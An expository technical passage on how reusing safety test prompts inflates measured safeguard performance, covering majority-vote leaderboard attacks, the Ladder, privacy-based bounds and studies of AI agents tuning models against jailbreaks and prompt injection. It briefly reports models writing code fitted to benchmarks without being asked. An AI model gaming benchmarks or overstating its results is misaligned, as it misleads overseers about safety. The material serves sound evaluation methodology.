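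The 64% follows from how often a single rule is right. On average, a draw from a bell curve lies √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from the mean. After the reversals, a typical rule is therefore right on 50 + 0.80 × 2.24, or 51.8%, of the test prompts. On any one test prompt, the hundred votes are independent and each is right with probability 51.8%. Right votes outnumber wrong ones by 3.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The majority is right whenever this lead is positive, which happens 64% of the time for a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation.

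For k rules and n prompts, the average lead is k × √(2/(πn)) and its standard deviation is √k, so the ratio of the two is √(2k/(πn)). Near the middle of a bell curve, each unit of that ratio adds about 1/√(2π), or 0.40, to the probability. Multiplying gives

measured accuracy ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

The second term is all overstatement, since the true accuracy is one half. It equals 14 percentage points when k is 100 and n is 500. Measured in standard errors of one score, it is 0.64 × √k, while the overstatement from picking a winner is m(k), which grows slowly. The approximation becomes inaccurate once k approaches n, so the table uses the bell curve itself.

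| Rules scored on 500 prompts | Best single rule | Majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.2% | 54.4% | 50% |
| 100 | 56.1% | 63.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57.7% | 87.0% | 50% |

Voting is hardly better than picking the best rule when there are ten rules, but it is far better when there are a thousand, because picking benefits from the luck of only one rule while voting adds up the luck of all of them.

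The union bound covers the first hundred rules but not the 101st, the majority vote. For scores near 50%, the relevant version uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that any of k fixed rules has a score more than ε from its true accuracy is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). For a hundred rules and 500 prompts, that allows an error of 9.1 points at 95% confidence. The best single rule's score is 6 points too high, which is within the limit, but the majority vote's is 14 points too high. The developer fixed the first hundred rules in advance, and only the majority vote depended on any results, so a single adaptive step pushed the error past the limit.

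Blum and Hardt drop the losing rules instead of reversing them. This discards half the information and would give about 60% here. They prove that the overstatement is at least on the order of √(k/n) with probability two-thirds. They also ran the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The public score improved strongly, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

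*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example without voting. An analyst has n samples with d measured attributes, all pure noise, and builds a linear model that adds up the attributes, giving each one the sign of its average in the sample. The model's true value is zero, but its measured value averages √(2/π) × √(d/n), the same ratio that appeared in the vote.

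This can happen even when the analyst has no intention of cheating. Sorrell's (2025) lecture notes in *Theory of Replicable ML* describe a learner that keeps each feature whose agreement with the label is about two standard errors above half, then takes a majority vote of those features. This is a fairly ordinary way to select features, but with enough useless ones it overfits in the same way. Hardt's post describes Freedman's paradox, a similar problem in regression. An analyst who wants to explain blood pressure by diet first keeps the foods that seem to correlate with it, then fits a model on those foods and runs a standard significance test. The test doesn't account for the discarded foods, so its result looks more convincing than it should.

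### The same trick at a 2% failure rate

The method carries over from guessing at 50% accuracy to a safeguard that fails on 2% of prompts. Suppose a developer has two classifiers, A and B, which each have a true failure rate of 2% and never fail on the same prompt. On a test of 500 prompts, A fails on ten and B fails on ten others. The developer writes a hundred routers, each of which assigns every possible prompt to A or B by a coin toss. Every router has a true failure rate of 2%.

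The routing makes no difference on 480 of the test prompts and decides between success and failure on the other 20. A hundred scores are enough to infer most of the right answers on those 20. After the developer reverses every router with more than ten failures, the best single router fails about four prompts, a measured rate of 0.8%. The majority vote of all hundred fails fewer than one on average, a measured rate of about 0.15%, but its true failure rate is still 2%.

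The vote is so effective because the hundred routers differ on only 20 prompts. In the formula, n should be the number of prompts on which the candidates' results differ, which can be very small late in tuning.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested the idea on results from four language model benchmarks. Their attack submits random routers that choose between two models for each prompt, then combines the routers by majority vote. It used up to 32,768 submissions. Even when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the gap between reused and held-out scores was at least 2 to 7 percentage points in the worst tenth of trials, depending on the benchmark. The gaps were larger when the attacker could also compare results by task.

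### How many prompts k questions need

Dwork and colleagues generalized these examples by asking how many random samples n from a population an analyst needs to answer k questions about it. Each question asks for the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1, and each answer should be within a tolerance τ of the truth. A failure rate is such an average, because the quantity is 1 for a prompt that defeats the safeguard and 0 for any other prompt.

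If the analyst fixes all k questions in advance, the sample size n needs to grow only with log k, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. If the questions are adaptive and the analyst answers them with sample averages, n has to grow in proportion to k. Dwork and colleagues derive this from earlier work on privacy, which showed that an analyst can reconstruct nearly all of a dataset with a number of questions proportional to its size. After that, the sample average can be badly wrong for a single further question. The standard remedy, a fresh sample for every question, also needs a total sample that grows in proportion to k.

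They showed that if whoever holds the test data adds a calibrated amount of random noise to each answer, n needs to grow only with about √k.

| How the analyst asks | Growth of the test with k | From 100 questions to 10,000, the test must be |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | log k | at most 2 times larger |
| Adaptive questions, plain averages | k | 100 times larger |
| Adaptive questions, noisy answers | √k, ignoring logarithms | about 10 times larger |

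Hardt inverts the last result, stating that the number of times an analyst can use a test set grows roughly as the square of the set's size.

Less accurate answers can lead to more accurate conclusions because adaptive overfitting works by collecting small accidents of the sample, and noise hides them. In the random-rules demonstration, the developer reverses a rule because it scored 48%. If each reported score includes random noise with a standard deviation of five points, the developer will often reverse the wrong rules. The majority vote then reaches about 56% instead of 64%, so its overstatement falls from 14 points to 6. But each single score is now uncertain by five points, which is a lot for a test of this size.

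The proof uses differential privacy, a standard from research on protecting confidential data. A procedure meets it if changing any one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. Dwork and colleagues show that an analyst who sees the data only through such a procedure can't overfit much, however the analyst uses the answers. If no single prompt has much influence on what the developer learns, the developer can't tune a configuration to individual prompts.

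The theorem is of little use for small tests because it requires a test size of the order of √k × (log k)^1.5 / τ^2.5. With a hundred questions (k = 100) and a tolerance of one percentage point (τ = 0.01), that is about ten million prompts if the unstated constant is one. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later sharpened the analysis. Even so, adding noise mainly helps people who ask a very large number of questions of a large dataset, which a developer with 500 prompts does not do.

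Another result in the same paper is closer to how safeguard teams work. If the analyst asks the k questions in r rounds, and each round depends only on the results of earlier rounds, n needs to grow with r × log k. In a simple version, a developer with 5,000 prompts splits them into ten sets of 500 and tests ten configurations on each set, designing each batch from the results on earlier sets. No configuration depends on the prompts that test it, so the union bound covers all hundred, and a clean result supports an upper bound of 1.5%. The paper's algorithm improves on this because the analyst doesn't have to announce when a new round starts, and the algorithm moves to a new set only when an answer has gone wrong through overfitting.

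Dwork and colleagues also found a method that can answer a number of adaptive questions exponential in the sample size n, almost as many as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance. Its running time grows with the number of possible data points, so nobody could run it on text prompts, whose possible wordings are practically endless.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows that no method that runs in a reasonable time can stay accurate for more than about n³ adaptive questions. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers the limit to about n². The noise method matches this limit, so in general any practical method needs a test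 that grows with about √k.

Both proofs use fingerprinting codes, which companies can use to trace pirated films. Each customer gets a copy with its own pattern of hidden marks, and if several customers mix their copies to disguise the source, the mixture can still be traced to at least one of them. In the proofs, the questions correspond to the marks and the sampled items to the customers who mix their copies. Accurate answers to enough questions reveal which items are in the sample. Hardt and Ullman need about n² questions to identify each item. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code, which excludes each item once it is identified, and find nearly the whole sample in about n² questions altogether.

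The analyst can then easily write a question on which the sample and the population disagree. The equivalent for a safeguard would be a configuration that blocks only the 500 test prompts. Its measured failure rate would be zero, although its true failure rate would be close to 100%.

The results hold only if the data is too varied for the sample to cover. If the sample is so large that it contains nearly every possible item in the right proportions, every average over it is accurate and reuse does no harm. Hardt and Ullman give the example of genetic studies, where samples are far too small for this, with a few hundred patients and millions of positions in the genome. Test sets for language models are also far too small, because even the longest list of prompts covers a tiny fraction of what a user could type.

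### What "worst case" means

These theorems are about worst-case accuracy, meaning that the answers must be accurate for every population and every efficient way of choosing questions. To prove that no method can guarantee this, Hardt and Ullman need only one population and one analyst that defeat each method. Their analyst knows everything about the population except which items are in the sample. A safeguard developer who knew that much would know every attack and how often it occurs, and could calculate the true failure rate without running a test.

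Developers need not behave like that analyst, or like the one who votes among random rules. A change to a system prompt or a training set usually affects many prompts at once, so a developer can't easily keep only the lucky part of each change and combine those parts. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who act only on clear improvements over their previous best get much of the protection of a more careful method. This may help explain why the overfitting researchers measure in practice is often mild. For a developer who works this way, the bound for a fixed list may be closer to the truth than √(k/n).

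Patching failed prompts one at a time is the habit closest to the worst case, because the gains on the test add up without cancelling out. After a few rounds, a developer's score can be as inflated as the one from the hundred rules, with far fewer than a hundred tests.

Automated tuning may also move practice towards the worst case. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies search loops in which a language model writes programs and a benchmark selects among them, and treats the loop as the adaptive analyst. It reports that leading models write code fitted to the benchmark's particular settings even when not prompted to game it. A developer could use the same kind of loop to make thousands of attempts at writing system prompts or classifier rules. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the weakness their attack exploits.

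## How much each test result reveals to the developer

A developer can fit a safeguard to the test prompts only by using what the results reveal about them. After a test, the developer might learn only whether the configuration passed, or might see its overall score, its score on each category of harm, or the prompts that got past the safeguard.

The union bound puts a rough price on each kind of feedback. If a test can return r different results, each further attempt multiplies the number of configurations that the developer might have reached by r. After a test with no failures, this adds ln(r)/n to the upper bound on the failure rate. For 500 prompts, the prices are:

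| What the developer sees | Possible results | Added to the upper bound by each further attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 0.14 points |
| Number of failures | 501 | 1.2 points |
| Number of failures in each of ten categories of 50 prompts | about 10¹⁷ | 7.9 points |
| The failed prompts | no limit | no limit |

The last row has no number because the failed prompts could contain any text. The other rows give worst-case figures, and the results can reveal much less to a developer who follows a strict rule about using them.

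### Pass or fail

Suppose the developer sees only "pass" or "fail" and releases the first configuration that passes. The developer writes the first configuration before any test, and each later one knowing only that all the earlier ones failed. Someone who knew the developer's habits well enough could therefore list the whole sequence before anyone collected the test prompts. The prompts affect only how many of those configurations the developer tests.

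The union bound therefore has to cover only k configurations, as it would for a list fixed in advance. If one of up to 100 attempts passes with no failures in 500 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.5%, even though the developer changed the safeguard after each failed attempt.

The argument still works if the developer makes random choices, such as the starting point of a training run, because we can treat them as made beforehand. The developer can also read about new jailbreaks between attempts, as long as the news doesn't come from the test prompts. But when a configuration fails, the developer must learn only that it failed. If the developer also learns whether it failed narrowly or badly, each failure can lead to two different next attempts, so the sequence branches.

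Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this rule into software that automatically tests each new version of a machine learning model. In one of its modes, the system answers "fail" until a version passes, and then asks for a new test set. This mode needs no more test examples than one that hides every result from the developer, even though the developer does learn something. However, the test set may not last, because one large enough for 32 versions is used up if the third version passes.

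Developers often want to keep changing a safeguard after it passes, for example to reduce wrongful refusals, and then test it again. If they allow themselves one earlier pass, 100 attempts can lead to 5,050 different configurations (k(k + 1)/2 for k attempts), and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test rises from 1.5% to 2.3%. If they allow any number of passes, the number of possible configurations doubles with each attempt and the bound reaches 14.5%. Renggli and colleagues calculate that testing 32 versions, with an error of at most one percentage point and 99.99% confidence, takes about 63,000 examples if the developer sees no results or stops at the first pass, and about 157,000 if the developer sees every result and keeps going.

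So the protection comes mostly from stopping further testing. In the demonstration with a hundred random rules, the developer used only whether each rule scored above or below half, which is pass-or-fail feedback with a pass mark of 50%. The majority vote still looked 14 points better than it was.

The optimizer's curse still applies when a developer stops at the first pass, so the developer needs the bound corrected for k attempts but doesn't need a further correction for having adapted.

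### One overall score

With pass-or-fail feedback, a developer can't tell whether a change helped. Blum and Hardt designed a method called the Ladder for machine learning competitions, in which an organiser holds the test data and contestants submit entries repeatedly. Adapted to failure rates, it works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. The contestant submits a configuration, and the organiser measures its failure rate without announcing it.
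3. If the rate beats the best announced rate by more than the step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and announces it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best.

A contestant who doesn't set a record learns only that the new configuration wasn't clearly better. It might have been slightly better or much worse.

This limits the leakage because a failure rate can fall by a full step only a limited number of times before it reaches zero. A list of which submissions set records and what rates were announced captures everything the contestant has learned. Blum and Hardt count these possible histories and apply the union bound to all the configurations they could lead to. With a well-chosen step, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With ordinary scores, the majority-vote attack can push the error to the order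 of √(k/n), so the Ladder slows the error's growth from the square root of k to less than the logarithm of k.

In a simplified ladder with 500 prompts, the person holding the test reports only whether the best failure rate so far is above 3%, at most 3%, at most 2% or at most 1%, and the series ends when a configuration has no failures. The best rate can only improve, so the developer sees at most three changes and learns only when each one happens and how far it goes. A hundred attempts can then lead to about 4.4 million possible configurations. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so a result with no failures still supports an upper bound of 3.7% on the true failure rate.

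If the holder reported the band for the latest configuration instead, the reports could go up as well as down, and the bound would be 28%. Both versions use the same four bands, so rounding alone gives much less protection than withholding results that don't set a new record.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, discuss combining rounding with an even split of the allowed risk among all modifications. They point out that the standard correction is too conservative when most modifications help or are highly correlated, and extend it to account for the correlation.

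Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't require choosing a step. A new configuration must beat the best one so far by more than the standard error of the difference between them. If it fixes a of the old configuration's failures and fails on b prompts that the old one handled, the net gain a − b must be more than about √(a + b). Fixing four prompts and breaking one is enough, but fixing six and breaking four isn't. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic, partly because adaptive choices break its assumptions. It also relies on a bell-curve approximation that works poorly when failures are rare, as they are for a good safeguard. For example, fixing two prompts and breaking none would pass the test, though it is weak evidence of a real improvement.

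They then tried the majority-vote attack on this version, and the bias was no larger than from picking the best of k random entries. Each new best score is harder to beat, so the attacker gets only about log k useful results. To check how much the Ladder disadvantages honest contestants, they recomputed the rankings for 1,785 submissions to a real photo-quality competition, and these barely changed. But that competition had little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent.

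The method is weaker when one contestant has many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would happen in a company where several teams tune safeguards against the same prompts, each with its own best score, and share their results. Keeping a single best score for all the teams should avoid this.

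### Scores by harm category

Safety tests often sort prompts by type of harm. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which compares models that judge whether text is safe, uses the demo set of an industry benchmark called AILuminate, in which each of the 1,200 prompts is labeled with a safety category. The researchers used those prompts only after choosing their models, so the results couldn't influence the choice. When a developer tunes a safeguard against such a suite and reads the category scores after every run, the scores can influence the tuning.

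Results for each category are worth reading, since an overall failure rate of 1% can hide a rate of 10% in a category that makes up a tenth of the test. But the Ladder depends on a single definition of "best". With several categories, different configurations can be best for different purposes, so many more results count as records.

Allouah and Duchi analyze tests with d criteria, where users can ask for the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria. In their example, three models are tested in turn on two criteria. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. With equal weights, the averages are 50%, 40% and 50%, so the third model would not be announced as a new best, even though it has the lowest error rate on the second criterion. When users can choose any weighting, each model sets a record under at least one, and the developer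 learns something about the test data from each record.

The longest possible series of such records grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k, the test has to grow with √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive questions. The √k requirement holds at a fixed level of accuracy, even if the organiser names only the best model and gives no scores.

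They also measured the effect with the attack built from random routers, running the same routers through two kinds of feedback. With overall feedback, the attacker saw a score only when it set a new record. With task-level feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on all of them and better on one. On HELM Capabilities, a benchmark with five tasks, the attacker saw scores for about 1,018 routers with task-level feedback and about two with overall feedback.

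| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap, task-level feedback | Score gap, overall records | False winners, task-level feedback | False winners, overall records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
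| Average | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

The score gap is the largest difference between the best score on the reused data and the best score on held-out data. In one trial in ten, the gap was at least as large as the table shows. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused data but not on the held-out data. The final router did not rank first on the held-out data in any trial.

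Announcing an improvement only when it exceeds a clear margin helps somewhat. When Allouah and Duchi set the margin at half a percentage point, the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities fell to 67% with task-level feedback and 8% with overall records. Wider margins reduced it further, but real improvements also went unannounced.

Product developers don't submit 32,768 random routers, so ordinary development may not behave this way. The theory doesn't settle the matter for a typical safety suite either. For a hundred attempts, log₂ k is about 6.6, but the theorem doesn't state the constant that multiplies it, so ten harm categories may or may not be enough for the worst case. In a simulation with 4,096 submissions, where log₂ k is 12, it took 36 criteria before every random candidate could leak its result. At the same ratio, a hundred attempts would need about 20 categories. A suite with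 ten probably leaks more than a single score but less than the worst case.

Test results should leak much less information when the developer sets a separate pass mark for each category than when it trades categories off freely. If users compare models on one criterion at a time and never blend criteria, the number of possible records grows only in proportion to the number of criteria, so the √k regime requires about as many criteria as attempts.

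Even without an attack, a developer can easily respond to noise in category scores. If a safeguard has a true failure rate of 2% in each of ten categories, with 50 prompts in each, there is a 56% chance that at least one category will show three or more failures, a rate of 6% or higher. The developer will work on that category. Unless the revised safeguard fails on mostly the same prompts, it will probably score better there, even if it is no better on fresh prompts. The developer will keep the change and may move on to the next category that looks bad.

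### The failed prompts

Suppose a configuration fails on ten of 500 prompts, and two developers each try to fix it.

The first developer puts the ten prompts on a blocklist, which stops only those exact texts. The second works out what the prompts have in common and writes several hundred new training examples that cover the general pattern. Suppose training on them fixes four-fifths of all the failures in the wider population, including all ten on the test. Both developers rerun the test and get zero failures, so by the rule of three, both would claim a failure rate of at most 0.6%. The true rate is 0.4% for the second safeguard and still 2% for the first.

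Neither developer's new score is evidence of which kind of repair they made. Both safeguards already handled 490 of the prompts, and both developers built their repairs from the other ten, which were the only ones that could have shown a difference.

A test on 500 new prompts would easily separate the two safeguards. The blocklist safeguard would fail about ten times and the retrained one about twice. If the developers treat more than five failures as a sign of memorising, they will misjudge the blocklist safeguard 6.5% of the time and the retrained one less than 2% of the time.

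A developer without fresh prompts could hold back some of the failures, for example by working from six and leaving the other four unread. A blocklist of the six would not block the other four. A repair that fixes four-fifths of failures would leave fewer than one of the four unfixed on average, and the chance that it would fix none of them is about one in 600. Four prompts are too few to measure how general a repair is, but they are enough to detect pure memorising.

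*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which describes a patch that restores safe behaviour to fine-tuned models, applies a similar principle to whole benchmarks. The researchers fitted the patch on about 60% of each benchmark's prompts and took their main scores from the other 40%. They note that both parts come from the same benchmarks, so the scores show how well the patch generalizes within the suite and not to different kinds of prompt. The split therefore addresses overstatement from reuse but not the mismatch error.

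The retest still has some value, because most of the 500 prompts played no part in the repair. If the developer had picked ten positions on the list in advance and built the repair from the prompts there, the other 490 would be a proper test. A repaired safeguard with a true failure rate above c would then pass all of them with probability at most e^(−490c). The developer didn't pick the positions in advance, so the union bound has to cover all of the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten prompts from 500. That gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate after the repair.

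The original test is more informative than the retest. The developer chose the configuration before the test, so ten failures in 500 put a 95% upper bound of about 3.4% on its failure rate. If the repair didn't break anything that worked before, the same bound applies to the repaired safeguard. A developer who has patched every failure is therefore better off quoting the first result, even though its pass rate is lower.

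Developers will still want to read failed prompts to learn what to fix. In the system that Renggli and colleagues built, the team that holds a test set can give it to the developers once it is used up. The developers can then read it and tune on it while the next test set stays hidden.

### Counting the bits in the final safeguard

Blocklists and general repairs also differ in how much text it takes to describe them. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) uses description length to bound how far a test score can mislead. It defines a model's description length as the number of bits in the shortest written description from which a referee could reproduce the result. The referee knows everything that was known when the test set was created, and nothing discovered since.

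There are 2ᵇ possible descriptions of b bits, and the referee would interpret each one without knowing the test data. They therefore form a list that was fixed before the test, and the union bound applies. For a safeguard with no failures on n prompts, this gives an upper bound of roughly

(b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

leaving out a small term for not knowing the length in advance. Each bit costs as much as one pass-or-fail result from a developer who doesn't stop at the first pass.

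Arora and Zhang estimate that technical English carries about one bit per character. At that rate, a blocklist of ten 100-character prompts takes about 1,000 bits to describe, while an added instruction to refuse harmful requests presented as fiction might take 60. If the model passes all 5,000 prompts in a test, the upper bound on its true failure rate is about 14% with the blocklist and 0.9% with the instruction. The bound is therefore lower for the repair that is more likely to generalize, and calculating it doesn't require judging the developer's intentions. With only 500 prompts, the bounds are over 100% and about 9%, which is too loose to be useful.

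The method was meant for larger tests. Arora and Zhang applied it to ResNet-152, an image-recognition model with a measured error of 4.49% on 50,000 ImageNet test images. Their description of the model takes 426 bits, which gives a 95% upper bound of 7.39% on its true error. This assumes that the referee already knows AlexNet, an earlier model whose design may not have been independent of the test set. Without that assumption, the bound rises to 8.49%, and a different way of counting English words brings it to 9.49%.

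Their rules for counting suggest what would lengthen a safeguard's description. A model's millions of parameters add nothing, because the referee can train a new copy from a random starting point. But the training recipe has to work from most starting points, so a developer who trains twenty copies and keeps the best must also specify which one, which adds about four bits. Any technique invented after the test set appeared needs a full explanation, because it may have become popular by doing well on that test. Training examples that a developer wrote after reading the failed prompts would presumably have to be included in full. If an older model generated the examples from a short list of rules, the description would need only the rules and the procedure.

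Unlike the other bounds in this section, this one doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so a developer who has lost count can still calculate it from the final configuration.

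## How much overfitting has been measured

The bounds so far allow for the most damaging series of attempts that the feedback permits. Researchers have also measured how far scores drifted on tests that people had tuned against for years. In the best-known cases, reuse had done little harm. Those cases come from image recognition and prediction contests, where tests are much larger than safety tests and errors are much more common. Two experiments with AI agents in 2026 more closely resembled how developers tune safeguards, and their results are more mixed.

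### New images for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could to gather new test images, 10,000 for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They ran dozens of existing models on both the original and new images. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

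The models that came after years of tuning did not lose the most, although they should have if reuse had caused the drop. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from about 57% to 44% on ImageNet, while the best model in the comparison fell slightly less, from about 83% to 72%. Each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one across the ImageNet models, and about 1.7 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came from slightly harder images, not from reuse.

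Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a form of regression to the mean. To match the difficulty of the old images, Recht's team had asked crowd workers whether each candidate image showed the object on its label, then picked new images that the workers accepted about as often as the old ones. Each image got only a few votes, so the acceptance rates were noisy. The pool of new candidates contained more poor images than the old test did, so a new image with a good rate was more likely than an old one to be a poor image with lucky votes. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

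This is more reassuring for people who use a reused test to choose between models than for people who quote its scores. The best CIFAR-10 model had an error rate of about 1.6% on the old images and 4.5% on the new ones. It was still the best model on the new images, but a developer who had promised an error rate below 2% would have been wrong by more than a factor of two. Claims about safeguards are usually also promises to keep errors below some rate.

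### Competitions with a hidden second half

The ImageNet comparison mixes the effect of reusing the test set with the effect of differences between the old and new images. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. The organiser splits the test data into two parts. Contestants submit predictions throughout the competition and see their scores on the public part. They see their scores on the private part, which decides the final ranking, only at the end. If the split is random, both parts contain the same kind of data, so any systematic gap between the two scores comes from tuning to the public part.

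In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public and private scores of submissions to more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, looking for submissions that did better in public. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data and scoring rules.

In a competition with 10,000 public examples and two possible labels, a contestant who used 1,000 submissions for the majority-vote attack on random rules would score about 10 points higher on the public examples than on the private ones, but real contestants evidently don't behave this way.

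Contestants may avoid overfitting the public part of the test data partly because it would lose them the competition when the private scores come out. Experienced contestants therefore keep their own validation data and distrust small public gains. A company that tunes a safeguard to its own test may never have it scored on held-out data.

### Why reuse did so little damage

One of several proposed explanations is that models resemble each other. Two models that are each right on 75% of images, with independent errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of images and differ on the other 37.5%. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that ImageNet models agree much more often than their accuracies alone would imply, as do models produced by large automated searches over training settings. Luck can separate two models' scores only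 through images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If two models differ on 15% of images instead of 37.5%, the random part of the gap between their scores is about 37% smaller. Mania and colleagues used this to tighten the union bound, which is the same idea as the correction for correlated configurations in the optimizer's curse.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proposed another explanation in *The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse*. Random guessing among a thousand labels is almost always wrong, so the score of a guess says very little about the true label of any one image. They showed that having m labels instead of two lowers the worst-case bias from the order of √(k/n) to at most the order of

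√(k log n / (mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger

For a thousand attempts on ImageNet's 50,000 images, and leaving out constants, the two-label formula gives 14 points and the thousand-label formula gives 2.

To publish a new model, a researcher also usually has to beat the previous best by a visible margin, which works like an informal version of the Ladder.

The formula for the optimizer's curse suggests a more mundane reason, which is that luck could add very little to the scores. A model with 80% accuracy on 50,000 images has a standard error of about 0.18 points, so even the best score among a thousand equally good models would be only about 0.6 points too high. The real improvement from AlexNet to the best model in Recht's comparison was about 26 points.

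### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

The closest experiment to safeguard tuning appeared in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had the job of training ten bad habits out of small open models with two to seven billion parameters. These habits included complying with jailbreaks, lying under pressure, flattering the user and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

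For each of the ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The loop ran as follows:

1. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, and proposed a training method.
2. A monitoring model checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, with about 200 test examples each on average, and reported the combined score and the score on each benchmark.
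5. The agents shared the result and started again.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all ten failures, and roughly 150 per failure were scored. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

The team then checked the winners in two ways. For each failure, it used one hidden benchmark that the agents never saw. It also ran an audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios meant to provoke the bad behaviour and a model grades the conversation. The team used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods before the audit, so it treated only the audit, which played no part in selection, as a true test.

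According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the tuned benchmarks, depending on the failure. On the hidden benchmarks, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods had done nothing useful. In the audit, the chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. So the agents found real improvements that held up beyond the scored examples.

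It is harder to tell how much smaller the gains on the hidden benchmarks were. Chen and colleagues chart these gains failure by failure but give no overall figure to compare with the 26% to 96%. Such a figure would also mix the overstatement from reusing benchmarks with the effect of switching to a different kind of benchmark. For jailbreaks, for example, the agents tuned on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the hidden benchmark was StrongREJECT, which uses other attacks and another grader. Still, the hidden benchmarks were not very different from the tuned ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the same study, explain that each had to test the same mechanism as the tuned ones, so a fix for lying under pressure did not have to stop a model from lying on instruction. The team could have measured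 the overstatement from reuse directly by setting aside part of each tuned benchmark and testing on those examples.

### Tuning to a single benchmark

Overfitting was clearest when the agents had only one benchmark to tune on. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in data, and saw scores only from the Open Prompt Injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on the other two benchmarks in the usual prompt-injection set. The negative figure means that the trained model did worse than the untrained one on that benchmark.

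Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents, each team tuning to one benchmark, trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. For all three teams, the average change on scores they had not tuned for was within 0.03 of zero. That average includes the share of harmless prompts that the model still answers, so a gain in resisting attacks could cancel a loss in helpfulness.

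Luck can't explain a result like 70.9%. A score on 200 examples has a standard error of at most 3.5 points, and even the best of 150 equally good methods should score only about 2.6 standard errors above its true rate. The method had learned to resist the kind of attack in that benchmark, but that resistance didn't transfer. It would probably have scored about as well on fresh prompts from Open Prompt Injection, so most of this gap is mismatch error, and tuning widened it.

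Tuning on several different benchmarks at once seems to have prevented most of this overfitting. Scoring by the geometric mean across benchmarks also helps, since a trick that works on only one gets no credit. Safeguard developers could easily copy both features. Chen and colleagues say the amount of transfer depends on which benchmark the agents tune to and is hard to predict, so they recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

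### How much of the score was luck

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scores is biased upwards. They don't estimate the bias, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a model passes 50% of the examples on each of four benchmarks before training and 75% afterwards, so it has closed half the gap to 100%. Each score after training has a standard error of 3.1 points, or about 6% of the original gap. Combining the four benchmarks reduces this to about 3%.

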